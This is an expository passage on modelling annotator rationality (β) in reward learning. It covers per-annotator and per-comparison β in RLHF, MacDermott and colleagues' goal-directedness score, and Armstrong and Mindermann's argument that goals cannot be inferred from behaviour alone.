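AI companies use the same kind of inference to train language models. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from their choices how to score answers, usually with the same β for every annotator. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes giving each annotator a separate β as a common way to handle differences in reliability. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) assumed that these βs were known in advance, and *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) added a procedure for estimating them.

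*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the βs and the scores together. It fixes the scale by giving the scores a standard size, and allows negative βs for workers who tend to choose the lower-scored option. The joint log-likelihood is not concave, so the algorithm is only guaranteed to reach a stationary point.

Shejole and colleagues tested the use of a separate β for each worker on 250,249 judgements by 4,091 workers about which of two faces was older. Separate βs put 79.21% of pairs in the right order, compared with 79.01% for a single β. The creators of the data set had already removed workers who failed easy test questions, which left little for the method to correct. The researchers then added artificial workers who chose at random, always picked the same side or answered backwards. As these grew to 44% of the workforce, the single-β model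 got much worse, while the model with separate βs declined much less. Estimating each worker's β is therefore most useful when nobody has screened the workers.

A company may have too few answers to estimate a separate β for each person. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) instead let β depend on traits such as age and education. They used 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a data set with 1,500 participants from 75 countries. Relative to a baseline group, β was 0.28 higher for people aged 55 to 64, 0.20 higher for people somewhat familiar with language models, and 0.08 lower for people unsure whether they had used one directly.

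The confidence intervals are very narrow, from 0.277 to 0.289 for the older group, but the formula treats all comparisons as independent even though each participant supplied about 28 on average. This β also measures agreement with a reward model fitted to everyone, so a group may score highly because its tastes are close to the majority's. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that annotators' traits predicted almost none of their inconsistency in PRISM and one other data set. The inconsistency depended more on the combination of person and topic.

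Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, therefore set β separately for each comparison. A language model estimates how likely it is that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, such as the gambler's fallacy. β is near 1 when bias is unlikely and near 0 when it is likely, so a choice that is probably biased has almost no effect on the reward model.

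The main test used questions with one sound answer and one biased answer, and labelled the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. Language models trained with a fixed β gave the sound answer only about 2% of the time, whether β was 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1. With a varying β, they gave it 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before this training. Skalse and Abate's theorem may explain why the fixed values did equally badly, because changing β for every comparison at once mostly rescales the rewards.

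The improvement came from the judge's knowledge of biases, not from an estimate of β. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four that it detected less than 55% of the time.

### Measuring goal-directedness

An observer may want to know how strongly an agent pursues a particular goal. β̂ is an awkward measure of this because it depends on the unit of payoff and is infinite for a perfect agent. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes maximum entropy goal-directedness, a score for how much better the goal predicts the agent's actions than random choice does.

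The score applies to Markov decision processes, which are tasks where the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. For each β, the observer computes the soft-optimal policy, which applies the logit rule to the soft values of a planner that allows for its own noise. The observer then chooses the β whose policy best predicts the agent and calculates

score = average of Σ [log P(action) − log(1/n)]

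where n is the number of available actions, the sum runs over the decisions in an episode, and the average is over the agent's behaviour. Because this average covers everything the agent might do and every chance outcome, it is concave in β, unlike the likelihood of some short records.

In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese. The mouse can see the cheese and moves towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1, a gap of 2. The best β therefore satisfies 2β = log(0.8/0.2) = log 4, so β = log 2, or 0.69. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is then

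0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50

Random choice gives log ½, or −0.69, so the score is 0.19.

| Mouse moves towards the cheese | β̂ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +∞ | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0% | −∞ | 0.69 |

A mouse that consistently avoids the cheese gets the same score as one that seeks it just as consistently. MacDermott and colleagues allow negative β because consistent avoidance is no more likely to be an accident than consistent pursuit. They mention that an observer can tell the two apart by making the score negative for any agent that does worse than random choice.

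For a single decision, the score is the average log-likelihood at β̂ minus the average at β = 0. In the example with payoffs of 2, 1 and 0 and choice counts of 60, 30 and 10, the score is (109.86 − 90.12)/100, or about 0.20. Doubling every payoff halves β̂ but leaves the score unchanged.

The score depends on the task as well as the agent. An agent with β = 1 scores 0.11 when choosing between two options 1 unit apart and 0.60 when they are 4 units apart, because it picks the worse option less often when the difference is larger. The maximum score also grows with the number of decisions and options. Scores are therefore comparable only within the same task, whereas β̂ can in principle carry over to other tasks.

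MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. As they made the agent choose at random more often, its score fell towards zero. They then scored optimal agents on larger and larger target areas, and the score fell again because reaching a large target is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

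If the goal is unknown, the observer can search over payoff functions as well as β and keep the highest score. That score stayed high when the target grew, because the optimal agent always headed for the nearest target squares and looked as if it wanted only those. If the payoffs can refer to the agent's own actions, any agent that always acts the same way in the same state gets the maximum score, because the observer can suppose it wants to act exactly as it does. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a language model on the text it writes would reveal little.

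### When payoffs and rationality are both unknown

Assuming that an agent wants to do whatever it does is one example of a general problem. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe an agent as a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each state, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. Even an observer who can predict the agent perfectly sees only the behaviour that the reward function and planner produce together.

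Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. Three extreme pairs always fit:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward function.
- The agent wants to do exactly what it does, and its planner is perfectly rational.
- The agent wants to avoid doing exactly what it does, and its planner always picks the worst action.

When several theories fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work for choosing between pairs of a goal and a decision procedure. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits the behaviour can generate it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. Adding a little code to a program for the behaviour is enough to produce any of the three extreme pairs, so all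 three are close to the simplest possible.

A believable account of a person would be longer because it has to describe the person's biases in detail. For example, it would have to specify that irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This claim is a conjecture, supported by the variety of human judgements about what is rational and by the failure of past attempts to find a simple rule. The problem of opposite goals doesn't depend on the conjecture, because reversing the reward function and making the planner pursue the opposite of whatever it receives gives the same behaviour and adds almost nothing to the program.

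By assuming the logit rule, an observer excludes most planners. For a single menu, only the scale and sign of the payoff differences remain unknown. The sign can matter when annotators may be hostile. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) points out that reversing the signs of the rewards and of every annotator's β leaves the likelihood unchanged, but a robot trained on the reversed rewards would do the opposite of what people want. Assuming that most annotators are trying to help would settle the sign, but the comparisons alone cannot confirm that assumption.

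A small departure from the logit rule brings back much of the ambiguity. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) allows people to have a default, a tendency to favour one answer regardless of its value. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 73% of the time, so the log odds are about 1. With β = 1, A may be worth 1 unit more than B, or it may be worth 2 units less, with a default toward A that adds 3 to the log odds. More comparisons of the same kind can't distinguish the two explanations, so the observer needs another kind of data or a restriction on the defaults.

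Calibration tasks, such as Ghosal and colleagues' assigned goals or Landolt and colleagues' choices between payments, can also provide data, as long as people choose as precisely when pursuing their own goals as they do in the test. Ghosal and colleagues' results for optimism show that this isn't always true, and they acknowledge that it may be hard to get a person to adopt an assigned goal.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) supplements comparisons between answers with questions about single answers. Its model gives each answer a normally distributed value with its own mean and standard deviation, and comparisons alone cannot identify both. Annotators therefore also judge whether an answer's value exceeds each of two fixed thresholds. If an answer passes a threshold of 0 in 84% of judgements and a threshold of 1 in 50%, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation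 is about 1. The two thresholds define the scale, so this works only if annotators apply them consistently.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the observer needs normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes, so they must already share some such assumptions. Horter and colleagues' judge applies them when it decides which answers reflect a bias. MacDermott and colleagues let payoffs depend only on outcomes, such as the agent's position, which excludes the agent that simply wants to act as it does. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data in 2019 but, according to Skalse and Abate, ran into significant practical difficulties.

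An observer can also examine how the agent reaches its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his is even stronger. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and expect to win because her hand is strong, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to lose because he seems confident. Her call fits both goals, even though they are opposites. A program that calls when the cards give it a better than even chance of winning is playing for money, while one that calls when Bob's manner suggests it will lose is not. To apply this test to a human Alice, the observer would have to know which activity in her brain represents the cards and which represents Bob's manner.
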